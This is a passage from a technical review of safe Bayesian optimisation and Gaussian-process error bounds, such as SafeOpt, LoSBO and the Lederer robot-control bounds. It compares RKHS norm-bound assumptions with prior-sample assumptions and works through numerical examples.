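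2. An input x′ joins the safe set Sₜ if some x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies lₜ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Within the safe set, SafeOpt looks for possible maximisers and for expanders. A possible maximiser has an upper edge at least as high as the best lower edge. An expander is an input that would make at least one new input safe if f there were as high as its upper edge.
4. SafeOpt tries the maximiser or expander with the widest band.

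For example, let D be a grid with spacing 0.01, S₀ = {0} and h = 0, with the squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale 1. The noise level is 0.1, λ is 0.01, δ is 0.05, and the engineer enters B = 2 and L = 2. A first trial at x = 0 returns 1. The determinant form of the multiplier is 5.26, and the lower edge of the confidence band at 0 is 0.990 − 5.26 × 0.0995 = 0.47. With L = 2, every input within 0.23 of 0 is safe. The band is widest at the ends of this region, so SafeOpt next tries 0.23 or −0.23.

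At x = 0.23 the lower edge of the band is −0.33, which is below the threshold, so SafeOpt is allowed to try this input only because of L. Berkenkamp and colleagues consider L hard to specify, and their practical version treats an input as safe if the lower edge of the band at that input reaches the threshold. In the example, this version would go no further than x = 0.15.

They also allow several safety functions besides the reward, and treat all of them as one function with an extra index, so the bound B applies to the combined function. If the kernel treats the functions as independent, their squared norms add up. For five functions with norm 2 each, B must therefore be at least √20 ≈ 4.5.

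### Where the norm bound enters the proof

The safety proof is an induction over rounds. Suppose every input in Sₜ₋₁ is safe and x′ joins in round t because of some x in Sₜ₋₁. Then

h ≤ lₜ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

The first inequality is the rule for joining the safe set, and the last is the Lipschitz condition. Only the middle one, lₜ(x) ≤ f(x), needs the norm bound. It holds for all inputs and rounds with probability at least 1 − δ if βₜ is a valid multiplier. Sui and colleagues took their multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues' theorem, which has the factor of 300. In the example, that multiplier would make the band at x = 0 wider than ±10, so SafeOpt could not leave S₀.

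Any other valid band would work in the middle step, including the Bayesian one, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out. The Lipschitz step is harder to transfer because a prior sample has no Lipschitz constant that can be known in advance. A Bayesian version therefore has to drop this step or reserve part of δ for it.

Papers in this field do not always keep the two assumptions apart. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents an add-on that checks an unsafe search algorithm's suggestions before anyone tries them. Its abstract describes regularity assumptions "in terms of a Gaussian process prior", but its theorem is a frequentist result that assumes sub-Gaussian noise and a known bound B on the safety function's RKHS norm. The theorem's multiplier also contains B. Both this paper and the original SafeOpt paper write that the norm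 bound "allows us to model" the function as a sample from a Gaussian process. This doesn't follow for the usual kernels on a continuous domain, because such a sample has infinite norm.

Sui and colleagues note that on a finite set of inputs, every function belongs to the RKHS of a universal kernel, a kernel whose RKHS functions can approximate any continuous function. Every function on such a set therefore has a finite norm, but not necessarily a small one. Sui and colleagues test SafeOpt on prior samples over a 50 × 50 grid and describe these samples as perfectly matching their assumptions. A sample on these 2,500 points has a norm of about √2,500 = 50, so the theorem would need a bound B of about 50. Turchetta and colleagues use samples on 200 points, with norms of about 14, and set the multiplier to 3.

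### Values and differences

In the ball of radius B, the reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit the size of f:

|f(x)| ≤ B √k(x, x).

Berkenkamp and colleagues limit a quadrotor's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. Their safety function is 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity during the flight, and their kernel has a standard deviation of 0.25. They set the multiplier to 2. If this value came from the theorem, B would have to be below 2, because the multiplier is B plus a noise term. The safety function could then never fall below −0.5, so no controller setting could make the vehicle turn faster than 1 radian per second. An engineer worried about a crash would be unlikely to accept that assumption. Berkenkamp and colleagues in fact describe their kernel as a prior "in the true Bayesian sense", and under this prior the safety function's value at a given setting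 lies between −0.5 and 0.5 with probability 95%.

The ball also limits how much f can differ between two points. The earlier bound on differences can be written as |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B d_k(x, x′), where the kernel distance d_k(x, x′) is the square root of k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, states the general result that every RKHS function is Lipschitz with respect to the kernel distance, with its norm as a Lipschitz constant. Turchetta and colleagues use this result to replace L by B in the safe set, as do Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. B then appears twice in the safety proof, in the band and in the Lipschitz step.

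The quadrotor example uses a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and lengthscale 0.2. Two settings whose time constants differ by 0.05 seconds have a kernel distance of 0.094, so with B = 2 their angular velocities can differ by at most 0.19 radians per second.

The strictness of this bound depends on the kernel. For two inputs 0.01 apart, the kernel distance is 0.01 for the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, but 0.14 for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel. With the same B, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel therefore allows the safety function to change fourteen times as much between these inputs.

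### Scale and lengthscale

Because rescaling the kernel also rescales the norm, "B = 2" has no meaning until someone has fixed the kernel's output scale.

The lengthscale can have a more drastic effect. For the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, consider a bump of height 1 and width w, exp(−x²/2w²). Its squared norm is

w²/√(2w² − 1)

if w is greater than 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, and infinite otherwise. The norm is 1 for w = 1, 1.10 for w = 0.8 and 2.36 for w = 0.71. A bump with w = 0.7 lies outside the RKHS, although it looks almost the same on a plot. So if f is a single bump of width 1 and the engineer enters a lengthscale of 1.5, no B is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues warn of this in their 2024 paper: f can belong to the RKHS of one squared-exponential kernel and not to that of another. Matérn kernels are more forgiving, since changing the lengthscale changes the norm of f but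 not whether it is finite.

### Constants, plateaus and corners

With the squared-exponential kernel, even a constant safety function c ≠ 0 lies outside the ball for every B. Suppose the parameter being tuned has no effect on safety, so that f(x) = 1 everywhere. In the basis ψⱼ(x) = exp(−x²/2) xʲ/√(j!) for lengthscale 1, the coefficients of f have to reproduce the power series of exp(x²/2). The odd ones are zero, and the squares of the even ones are

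1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125, …

They shrink so slowly, roughly like 1/√j, that their sum is infinite.

The same holds for every nonzero polynomial on any domain with an interior. *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) restates this theorem, and *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends it to a much larger class of smooth kernels that depend only on x − x′. However, the RKHS of a Matérn kernel on a bounded interval does contain the constants. For example, the constant 1 has norm 1.22 for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel on the interval from 0 to 1.

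Adding a constant term to the kernel solves the problem. The RKHS of the kernel k(x, x′) = 1 contains only constants, and the norm of a constant c is |c| (*Additive interaction modelling using I-priors*, 2020). With a constant v added to the squared-exponential kernel, a function g + c has squared norm ‖g‖² + c²/v. The new RKHS still excludes sloped lines, which need a linear term in the kernel as well.

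The missing constant matters little in practice. On the interval from −1 to 1, the sum of the first four nonzero terms of the series is within 0.002 of the constant 1 and has norm 1.48.

A saturated signal is a more serious case. Suppose f is the measured distance to an obstacle, and the sensor reports at most half a metre. Then f is constant over a range of settings and lower elsewhere. Functions in the squared-exponential RKHS are analytic, and an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. So f lies outside the RKHS, and smoothing the transition doesn't help if part of f is still exactly flat.

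A kink has the same effect. If a robot arm touches a surface at some setting, the contact force is zero up to that point and then rises steeply, so a safety function based on the force has a kink there. Changing to a Matérn kernel often doesn't help. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel on d parameters is a Sobolev space of order above d/2, while a function that is smooth except for a kink along a surface has Sobolev order below 3/2. With three or more parameters, the RKHS of every Matérn kernel therefore excludes such a function.

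### The same list for a prior sample

The table below compares the two assumptions for the squared-exponential kernel with variance 1, on an interval ten lengthscales long. The RKHS ball has radius B = 3.

| Property of f | f in the ball | f a prior sample |
|---|---|---|
| Lies between −3 and 3 at a given input | certain | probability 99.7% |
| Lies between −3 and 3 everywhere | certain | probability at least 96% |
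| Slope at most 3 per lengthscale everywhere | certain | probability at least 93% |
| Analytic | certain | probability one |
| Constant, or with a plateau or corner | impossible | probability zero |
| Finite RKHS norm | certain | probability zero |

Every function in the ball satisfies the limits on size and slope, but a sample from the prior satisfies them only with some probability. Each sample from this prior has a finite Lipschitz constant on the interval, but the constant varies between samples. With rougher kernels, samples may have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, with probability one, a sample drawn with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel violates |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C d_k(x, x′) at some pair of nearby inputs for every constant C.

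The objection that f has a plateau or a corner therefore applies to both assumptions. Suppose f(x) = 1 up to x = 1 and then falls with slope 1.8 until the domain ends at x = 1.8. For B = 2 and lengthscale 1, this function stays within the limits on values and on differences. Exact measurements at 0, 0.5 and 1 all return 1. At x = 1.6, the posterior mean is 0.91 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.28. The lower edge of the band there is 0.34 for the ball and 0.35 for the Bayesian 95% band. Both are above h = 0, so x = 1.6 seems safe under either assumption, although the true value is −0.08.

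The two bands fail for the same reason. Under this kernel, three equal measurements are evidence that f stays nearly level beyond them, which is false because f has a corner. Switching between the GP and RKHS interpretations would not have helped, but a rougher kernel might have. The two interpretations also share remedies. For example, adding a constant term to the kernel gives the GP prior a random offset and adds constant functions to the RKHS.

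The two assumptions contradict each other only in the last row of the table. The objections that f is too rough to have a finite norm, or that nobody knows a bound on that norm, apply only to the frequentist guarantee. The weakness of the Bayesian guarantee is that it requires f to be typical of the prior. The constant function in the example above is about as harmless as a safety function can be, but it is not typical, because no sample looks like it over many lengthscales.

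### Is there always an RKHS function close to f?

Tokmak and colleagues call the assumption that f lies in the RKHS "in general, non-restricting". Many kernels are universal, so for any ε > 0, some RKHS function is within ε of f everywhere, even if f lies outside the RKHS. The argument is correct about membership, but the theorem also needs a bound on the norm, and closer approximations can require ever larger norms.

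If f is outside the RKHS, the norms of its approximations must grow without limit as ε goes to zero. Suppose functions g₁, g₂, … all have norm at most B and converge to f at every input. On any finite set of inputs, the smallest norm of any RKHS function that matches f is the limit of the smallest norms of those that match the gₙ, so it is also at most B. Since this holds for every finite set, f must be in the RKHS with norm at most B. So for any fixed B, the ball of functions with norm at most B stays at some positive distance from an f outside the RKHS.

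How fast the norms grow depends on the kernel. For example, a triangle wave between −1 and 1 with period 1 has a Fourier series with only odd frequencies j and coefficients proportional to 1/j². Truncating the series gives an approximation that belongs to the RKHS of every periodic Sobolev kernel. The table gives its norm for the kernels of order 2 and 3.

| Largest error ε | Norm, order 2 | Norm, order 3 | Misspecification term after 50 trials, λ = 0.01 |
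|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 64 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 8.2 | 1,900 | 0.07 |

For the squared-exponential kernel, the RKHS norm needed to approximate a function with a corner to within ε grows faster than any power of 1/ε. Universality guarantees that an approximation exists but doesn't limit its norm, so it is less useful for choosing the norm bound B when the kernel is smoother.

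The last column comes from a way of making the defence rigorous. Write f = g + e, where g has norm at most B and e is never larger than ε. The measurements of f are then measurements of g with an additional error of up to ε each. These errors shift the posterior mean at x by at most ε√t times the length of the vector of regression weights, and that length is at most σₜ(x)/√λ. This gives

|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ (βₜ + ε√(t/λ)) σₜ(x) + ε,

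where βₜ is the usual multiplier for g. The term ε√(t/λ) is the misspecification term. It allows f to lie outside the RKHS, provided the engineer knows both ε and a norm bound for some function within ε of f.

With the order-2 kernel, the norm and the misspecification term add up to 7.9 for ε = 0.1, 3.3 for ε = 0.01 and 8.2 for ε = 0.001. So ε = 0.01 gives a usable band for a function that the original theorem doesn't cover. With the order-3 kernel, the smallest of the three sums is 8.9. The misspecification term grows with the number of trials, because the errors e(xᵢ) don't average out as noise does.

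Fiedler and colleagues hold that existing work on misspecification, including Bogunovic and Krause (2021), doesn't help SafeOpt, and they warn that its optimisation schemes may try unsafe inputs. This is a fair criticism of algorithms designed to maximise reward. But the band above would still be valid in SafeOpt, since it does not depend on how the search picks its inputs. Its drawback is that it requires two unknown numbers instead of the one in the original band.

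### Can an engineer know B?

Fiedler and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that assuming the safety function is in the RKHS is mostly harmless, and that requiring a known bound on its norm is "a severe limitation". The second claim is hard to dispute, but the bump of width 0.7 and the corner suggest that the first is too strong for the squared-exponential kernel.

Their longer 2024 paper reviews the known formulas for the RKHS norm and finds none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Formulas that use the values of f on finite sets of inputs give only lower bounds. Others need every coefficient of a series or the whole Fourier transform of f. For the squared-exponential kernel, the Fourier formula shows that a plot of f would help little, because a ripple with a wavelength of 1.26 lengthscales adds as much to the norm as a very slow wave about 500 times as high.

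The facts an engineer is likely to know about f, such as its size and steepness, also give only lower bounds on B. They can't show that any particular value is large enough. If f reaches 3 somewhere and k(x, x) = 1, then B must be at least 3. If f has a slope of 5 and the lengthscale is 1, B must be at least 5.

Choosing a very large B would slow SafeOpt down and still not guarantee safety. In the first example, B = 10 would raise the multiplier to 13.3 and reduce the lower edge of the band at x = 0 to −0.33, so SafeOpt would have to repeat the starting controller before it could try anything else. Even B = 10 might be too small, because no one can say what counts as large when f is unknown. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs when B was a quarter of the true norm.

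The alternative from Fiedler and colleagues, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), does not use the RKHS norm in its safety rule. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and noise that never exceeds a known bound E. After a reading y at x, an input x′ becomes safe if y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. If both assumptions hold, every trial is certain to be safe, whatever the kernel. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe input to try next, so the engineer can tune the multiplier without affecting safety. With L = 2, E = 0.1 and a first reading of 1, LoSBO can move 0.45 away from the start, compared with 0.23 for SafeOpt in the first example. For the function with the corner, exact readings and L = 2 allow inputs up to 1.5, where f is still 0.1. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best input it can safely reach, though Fiedler and colleagues report good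 exploration in their experiments.

Tokmak and colleagues, who estimate B from data instead, reply that Lipschitz constants are also unknown and about as hard to estimate. That is true of estimation from data, where even the first measurements have to be safe, but an engineer may be able to derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. A bound on the RKHS norm is also a stronger assumption than a bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the squared-exponential kernel with variance 1, a norm bound B implies a Lipschitz constant of B divided by the lengthscale. The converse does not hold, since the function with the corner has a Lipschitz constant of 1.8 but no finite B.

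## Robot control under the assumption of a prior sample

LoSBO requires a Lipschitz constant instead of the RKHS norm. In their 2019 paper, Lederer and colleagues also avoid the norm. They assume that the unknown function f is a prior sample, which lets them compute the safety band from the kernel and the data. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) extends the method and defends the assumption at greater length.

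In both papers, f is an unknown part of a robot's dynamics, such as the effect of gravity on a joint, that the controller has to cancel. The measurements are complete before the controller starts, so the band has to hold for only one data set, not for every round of a search. However, someone must first collect the data without damaging the robot.

### The error bound, term by term

The proof uses an imaginary grid, like the one for GP-UCB on a continuous domain, with every input within a distance τ of a grid point. The number of points this takes is the covering number M(τ), which for a box with d sides of length r is at most (1 + r/τ)ᵈ. On the grid, the argument for a finite set of inputs gives the multiplier

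c = √(2 log(M(τ)/δ)).

Between grid points, f, the posterior mean μ and the posterior standard deviation σ can all change, and each change adds a term. With probability at least 1 − δ, every x in the domain satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ c σ(x) + (L_f + L_μ) τ + c ω(τ).

L_f is a Lipschitz constant of f, and L_μ is one of the posterior mean. For N measurements y and a kernel with Lipschitz constant L_k, L_μ is at most L_k √N ‖(K + λI)⁻¹y‖. The last term contains ω(τ), the most that σ can change over a distance τ, which is at most

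√(2τL_k (1 + N ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖ max k)).

The grid is used only in the proof, so making it finer does not add computing time. In their first simulation, Lederer and colleagues use a 10-by-8 domain, 81 measurements, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and τ = 10⁻⁸. The table shows how τ affects the bound in this setting, for a squared-exponential kernel with variance and lengthscale 1, measured values of at most 3, and L_f = 100.

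| Grid width τ | Multiplier c | Added terms together |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.6 | 0.095 |
| 10⁻¹² | 11.4 | 0.0011 |

The multiplier barely grows as the grid becomes finer, but it is larger than it needs to be. Before any measurement, a multiplier of about 4.1 would be enough, by a standard approximation for the maximum of a smooth Gaussian process. This slack gives some protection against a badly scaled prior. If the true standard deviation of f were twice the assumed one, the initial band with c = 9.6 would still hold.

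### A Lipschitz constant from the prior

An engineer can sometimes derive L_f from a simplified physical model. Otherwise, Lederer and colleagues obtain it from the prior, because the derivative of a prior sample is also a Gaussian process. The derivative's kernel is ∂²k/∂x∂x′, so for a squared-exponential kernel with standard deviation s and lengthscale ℓ, the slope at any input has standard deviation s/ℓ.

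The last step bounds the largest slope over the whole domain. Dudley's entropy integral bounds the average of this maximum, based on how many clearly distinguishable inputs the domain contains. The Borell–TIS inequality then limits how far the maximum can rise above its average. The resulting bound L_f holds with probability at least 1 − δ_L, so the total failure probability of the band is at most δ + δ_L.

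These constants are very loose. For the squared-exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1 on an interval of length 10 and δ_L = 0.01, the 2019 formula gives L_f = 112 and the 2021 formula gives 37, although 3.6 would be enough. In their simulation, Lederer and colleagues find the constant too large by a factor of 10 to 100. This hardly affects the band, because L_f appears in it only multiplied by τ.

### From the band to a stable controller

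The simplest system in the 2019 paper has a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, with

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = f(x) + u,

where u is the motor command and a dot means the rate of change. The controller subtracts the estimate μ(x) from its command and adds a linear correction towards the target trajectory. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in position and velocity, and q = a e₁ + e₂ for some a > 0, the correction is such that

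q̇ = f(x) − μ(x) − G q,

where G is the controller's gain. The stability argument uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory, much as energy does in a damped system. For V = q²/2,

V̇ ≤ |q| (|f(x) − μ(x)| − G|q|),

so q shrinks as long as |q| is larger than the model error divided by G. If the band has a half-width of 0.5 and G = 2, then |q| falls to 0.25 or less. The engineer can reduce this limit with a higher gain or with more data. The argument needs no separate probability for each moment, because if the band holds on the whole domain, it holds wherever the robot goes.

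Under the 2019 theorem, the length of the error vector (e₁, e₂) falls to at most the half-width divided by G√(a² + 1). This radius is too small. If a = 1, the target is a fixed position, and the model error is a constant 0.5, the system comes to rest with e₂ = 0 and e₁ = 0.25, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.18. A limit on |q| confines the two errors to a strip in their plane, and the theorem's disc does not contain that strip.

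The 2021 paper has a sounder version, which uses V = eᵀPe, where e is the whole error vector and P solves AᵀP + PA = −I. The matrix A describes how the errors would evolve if the model were exact. V decreases wherever ‖e‖² is greater than 2|eᵀp| times the half-width of the band, where p is the last column of P. The guaranteed region is the smallest level set of V that contains all the states where this condition fails. Lederer and colleagues also restrict the starting states so that the robot cannot leave the domain on which the band holds.

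### The simulated robot arm

The main demonstration uses a planar arm with two joints and links of unit length and mass. Its state consists of two angles and two velocities, each between −π and π. Both joints have to follow sinusoidal targets. In the 2019 version, the 81 training points lie between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, a region that covers about 1% of the state space by volume. The gain is 7. The 2021 version spreads the points from −1.5 to 1.5 and uses a gain of 15.

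In both versions, the joints approach their targets, and the theorem gives a region around the target movement that the arm should not leave after an initial phase. With τ = 10⁻⁸ in four dimensions, the multiplier is about 13. Both versions use a simulated arm, although the 2021 paper at one point calls it a real-world application.

The experiment shows that the whole calculation is feasible, taking 39 seconds on a laptop processor in 2019. It doesn't test the assumption that f is a sample from the prior. The arm's dynamics are one fixed function from a robotics textbook, and Lederer and colleagues take L_f as known here instead of deriving it from the prior.

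The same question arises more sharply in the smaller simulation, where the unknown function is 1 − sin x₁ + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)) and the kernel is squared-exponential. The function lies outside the RKHS because it does not tend to zero at large inputs. It is not a plausible prior sample either, because the power series of a sample converges everywhere, while the last term's power series around x₂ = 0 converges only for |x₂| < π. The controller still works, with larger errors and a larger guaranteed region on the side of the domain that has no data.

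Lederer and colleagues give three reasons why earlier bounds were unsuitable for the arm: they exclude Gaussian noise, they contain constants that are hard to compute, such as the maximum information gain, and they require the RKHS norm of the dynamics. Only the last reason still holds, because Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound already allowed Gaussian noise, and a determinant computed from the actual inputs can replace the maximum information gain.

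### Is a prior sample the weaker assumption?

Lederer and colleagues also claim, more generally, that the assumption of a prior sample is "weaker" than a norm bound because the sample space is far larger than the RKHS. For the squared-exponential kernel, they say, the sample space equals the space of continuous functions. This argument conflates several distinct sets. In the table, a function has the expansion Σᵢ aᵢ√ρᵢ φᵢ in the kernel's eigenfunctions.

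| Set | Which functions belong to it | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| RKHS | those with a finite sum of aᵢ² | 0 |
| Functions actually drawn | for example, those whose average aᵢ² tends to 1 | 1 |
| All convergent series | those for which the series converges, whatever the aᵢ | 1 |
| Topological support | those with positive prior probability in every neighbourhood | 1 |

There is no smallest set that contains a prior sample with probability one, but the condition in the table is a useful description because samples satisfy it with probability one. For every RKHS function, the average of aᵢ² tends to 0, so the set of functions that satisfy the condition does not overlap with the RKHS.

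The 2021 paper defines the sample space as the set of all convergent series. This set doesn't depend on the eigenvalues, so it doesn't determine how smooth the samples are. For example, the periodic Sobolev kernels of order 1 and order 2 have the same sines and cosines and therefore the same set of series, but samples from the first are nowhere differentiable and samples from the second have a continuous derivative. The set also differs from the space of continuous functions. It includes functions with jumps if convergence means convergence in mean square over the domain, and it excludes some continuous functions if convergence means uniform convergence, because their Fourier series diverge at some point.

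The statement about continuous functions is true of the topological support but false of the samples, which are all analytic. *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression* (Ghosal and Roy, 2006) shows that the support contains every continuous function if the functions generated by the kernel can approximate all of them. Karvonen explicitly separates such results from results about where the samples lie. Even the 2018 review by Kanagawa and colleagues, which the 2021 paper cites for its sample space, places the samples only just outside the RKHS.

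Lederer and colleagues cite *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) for the claim about continuous functions. According to its abstract, the risk of the estimate tends to zero for every continuous function under squared-exponential and Matérn priors. This result concerns regression with unlimited data, and it doesn't imply that a band computed from 81 measurements contains f.

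### Why a larger set gives no stronger guarantee

No band of finite width can contain every continuous function, because a continuous function can pass through all the data and take any value elsewhere. The theorem's Lipschitz condition does little to fix this. With L_f = 100, f could be zero at every measurement and reach 100 at a distance of one from the nearest measurement, where the band extends less than 10 in either direction.

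The guarantee must therefore come from the probabilities that the prior assigns, not from f's membership in a set. With δ = 0.01, f leaves the band with probability at most 1% over the draw of f and the noise. Because the RKHS has prior probability zero, the theorem would still hold even if every function in the RKHS left the band.

Every neighbourhood of an RKHS function g has positive probability under the prior, but this probability can be too small to affect a safety guarantee. Take the probability that a prior sample stays within ε of g everywhere, and divide it by the same probability for the zero function. As ε shrinks, this ratio approaches exp(−‖g‖²/2), which is about 2 × 10⁻²² if g has norm 10. A guarantee with a failure probability of 1% could therefore fail for g and for every function sufficiently close to it.

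Lederer and colleagues also argue that a wrong lengthscale or output scale can break a fixed norm bound, while the assumption of a prior sample stays valid for any choice of them. Again, the second claim is true of the prior's support but not of its samples. If f is a sample from a prior with twice the assumed standard deviation, its average aᵢ² tends to 4 instead of 1, and the assumed prior gives such functions probability zero. Two squared-exponential priors with different lengthscales also have no typical functions in common, because their RKHSs are different sets of functions. By the Feldman–Hájek theorem, two Gaussian priors can share typical functions only if their RKHSs are the same set.

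The Bayesian assumption is therefore much more specific than the frequentist one in one respect. A function in the ball of radius B also lies in every larger ball, so a cautious engineer can increase B and lose only efficiency. The Bayesian assumption specifies a single distribution, so choosing a broader prior means making a different assumption that doesn't include the old one, although the broader prior may well give a safer band.

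### Checking the prior against physics

The better argument for the Bayesian approach is practical, because an engineer can compare the prior with known facts about machines. Suppose the unknown torque in a joint stays below 6 newton-metres and changes by at most 3 newton-metres per radian. A squared-exponential prior with standard deviation 2 newton-metres and lengthscale 2 radians puts both limits at three standard deviations. Over one full turn of the joint, a prior sample then stays within both limits with probability at least 96%. The same two facts would give only lower bounds on B.

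The 2021 paper builds such knowledge into the fitting of the kernel. The engineer states how large f and its slopes are likely to become, and the fit is restricted to kernels whose samples could become that large. This matters when the data come from a part of the domain where f barely changes. In one test, f(x) = (1 − tanh(100x₂)) x₁, which is practically zero for positive x₂ and close to 2x₁ for negative x₂. All 20 measurements have positive x₂, so an unconstrained fit produces a model in which f is small everywhere, and f leaves the band in much of the other half. Over 1,000 repetitions, the constraints reduced these violations considerably.

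A search that starts from a small safe set has the same problem, so the idea is worth using more widely. But the constraint is weak as implemented, because it relies on the loose formulas for the largest value and slope. In another test, the engineer knows that f reaches 1.5 on a square of side 8. With lengthscale 1, the constraints still permit a prior standard deviation of 0.033, which would put 1.5 at 45 standard deviations from the prior mean. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Drawing a few hundred functions from the prior and looking at their maxima would be a stricter check.

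### When the lengthscale is unknown

All of this assumes that the engineer has chosen a kernel. In practice, most people fit the lengthscale by maximum likelihood and then treat it as known. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) addresses the overconfidence this causes.

Two measurements are enough to show the problem. Suppose the readings are 1 at x = 0 and 0.95 at x = 0.2, with λ = 0.01 and threshold h = 0, and the lengthscale ℓ is either 0.5 or 5. The data are 2.7 times as likely under ℓ = 5 as under ℓ = 0.5. With ℓ = 5, the posterior mean at x = 2 is 0.87 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.36, so a band of two standard deviations stays above the threshold and the algorithm may try x = 2. With ℓ = 0.5, the data barely constrain the value at x = 2, and the lower edge of the band is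 about −2, below the threshold.

Capone and colleagues put a prior on the lengthscale too. If both values are equally likely beforehand, the shorter one still has a probability of 27% after the two readings. Any range that contains the lengthscale with 95% probability must then include it, and the algorithm stays where it is. In general, the method finds a range from ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains the lengthscale with probability 1 − δ given the data. It then uses the posterior standard deviation for ℓ′, the shortest lengthscale in the range, multiplied by

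γ (c + 2‖y‖/√λ), with γ = √(ℓ″/ℓ′).

Here c is the largest multiplier needed for any lengthscale in the range, and γ ensures that the band covers the posterior standard deviations for all of them. The term with ‖y‖ accounts for differences between the posterior means. With several parameters, γ is the product of the factors for each one, so it is 1,000 if the range runs from 0.5 to 5 in each of six parameters.

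Capone and colleagues see no evident way to do this in the frequentist reading, though part of it carries over. For the kernels they consider, a function with norm B under the longest lengthscale has norm at most γB under the shortest, so an engineer who already knows the range of lengthscales can multiply the norm bound by γ. But the frequentist assumption gives no way to infer that range from data, because a fixed f has no distribution over lengthscales. The Bayesian reading does, which is an advantage, but it requires an additional prior over lengthscales that the user has to justify. In the early rounds of a safe search, when the data are all close together, that prior largely determines the range.

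The full multiplier is also too large to use. In the example with two readings, it is nearly 100 even for c = 3. Capone and colleagues therefore set the squared multiplier to 2 in their experiments, which by their formula gives a half-width of about 1.4 standard deviations. They keep the standard deviation for the shortest lengthscale, so the experiments test that choice of lengthscale, not the theorem. On 850 training points from a real robot arm, 8% of test values fell outside their band, compared with 98% for a fitted lengthscale and 76% for averaging over lengthscales. On Boston house prices with 450 training points, 35% still fell outside their band. These rates overstate how often the band fails, because the test values contain noise and the standard deviation, as defined, describes only the uncertainty about f.

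In a simulated control task with ten training points, the band determined the controller's gains. The method reached the desired tracking error over 100 runs, while both alternatives did not.

### Bounds from chaining

Adding up failure probabilities over neighbouring grid points gives a loose bound, and chaining avoids much of this looseness. It approximates each input on a series of finer and finer grids and bounds only the changes in f from one grid to the next. Liu and Kok (2026), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, use it to bound the expected maximum of f over a domain. They believe this is the first use of chaining in Gaussian-process regression, although Lederer and colleagues rely on Dudley's integral, itself a chaining result, for their Lipschitz constant. An expected maximum is not enough for safety, because f can exceed it in a large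 share of draws.

Their bound for a single input is simpler. If s is a nearby reference input, then with probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) differs from f(s) by at most √(2 log(2/δ)) times the kernel distance between x and s. For δ = 0.01, the factor is 3.26. Liu and Kok say they assume a function of bounded RKHS norm, but this inequality is about a Gaussian random variable, so it requires f to be a prior sample and gives no bound for a fixed f.

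They report better scores than the 2019 bound on all six of their data sets. The score, where lower is better, combines interval width with a steep penalty for covering too few test points. On Boston house prices at the 99% level, their Matérn version scores 0.76, the 2019 bound 1.47 and the ordinary Bayesian interval 5.95. With exact measurements, σ(x) is never larger than the kernel distance to the nearest measured input, and the ordinary interval multiplies σ(x) by only 2.58. If the prior were right, the ordinary interval would be narrower and still have the correct coverage, so the improvement over it cannot come from a sharper analysis of prior samples. The ordinary interval's poor score suggests that the fitted prior was wrong for these data, and that a cruder, wider interval was less affected by the error.

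### A probability without a stated source

Recent work on safe exploration still mixes the two readings. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, start from a known linear model of a process and learn the remaining dynamics g while the process runs. Their safety condition is a Lyapunov inequality that has to hold for every g in the band. They require that

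Pr( ‖g(x) − μₜ(x)‖ ≤ βₜσₜ(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ for all x,

but do not say whether this probability is over g, over the noise or over both. Their other statements point in opposite directions. They model g as a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero, yet their formula for βₜ contains a bound B on the RKHS norm of g, which is infinite for draws with the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels in their tests.

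The numbers in the simulations fit the Bayesian reading. For a process with three connected water tanks, Tonini and colleagues give a risk level of 0.06 and a multiplier of 2.797. The multiplier equals √(2 log(3/0.06)), which covers three Gaussian errors at a single state and time and includes no norm bound. Dividing the same risk among the roughly 2,000 steps of their run would require a multiplier of 4.8. They list the missing treatment of cumulative risk as a limitation.

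As with the fleet of machines, the ambiguity matters to the operator of one plant because only a probability over the noise applies to that plant. In the two-dimensional benchmark that Tonini and colleagues use, g is the fixed polynomial x₂². This function lies outside the squared-exponential RKHS, and the corresponding prior draws it with probability zero. With that kernel, the nominal 95% band contained only 34% of the test points. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, whose RKHS and prior samples both consist of polynomials of that degree, the band contained all of them.

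## Fixed functions tested against Gaussian-process bands

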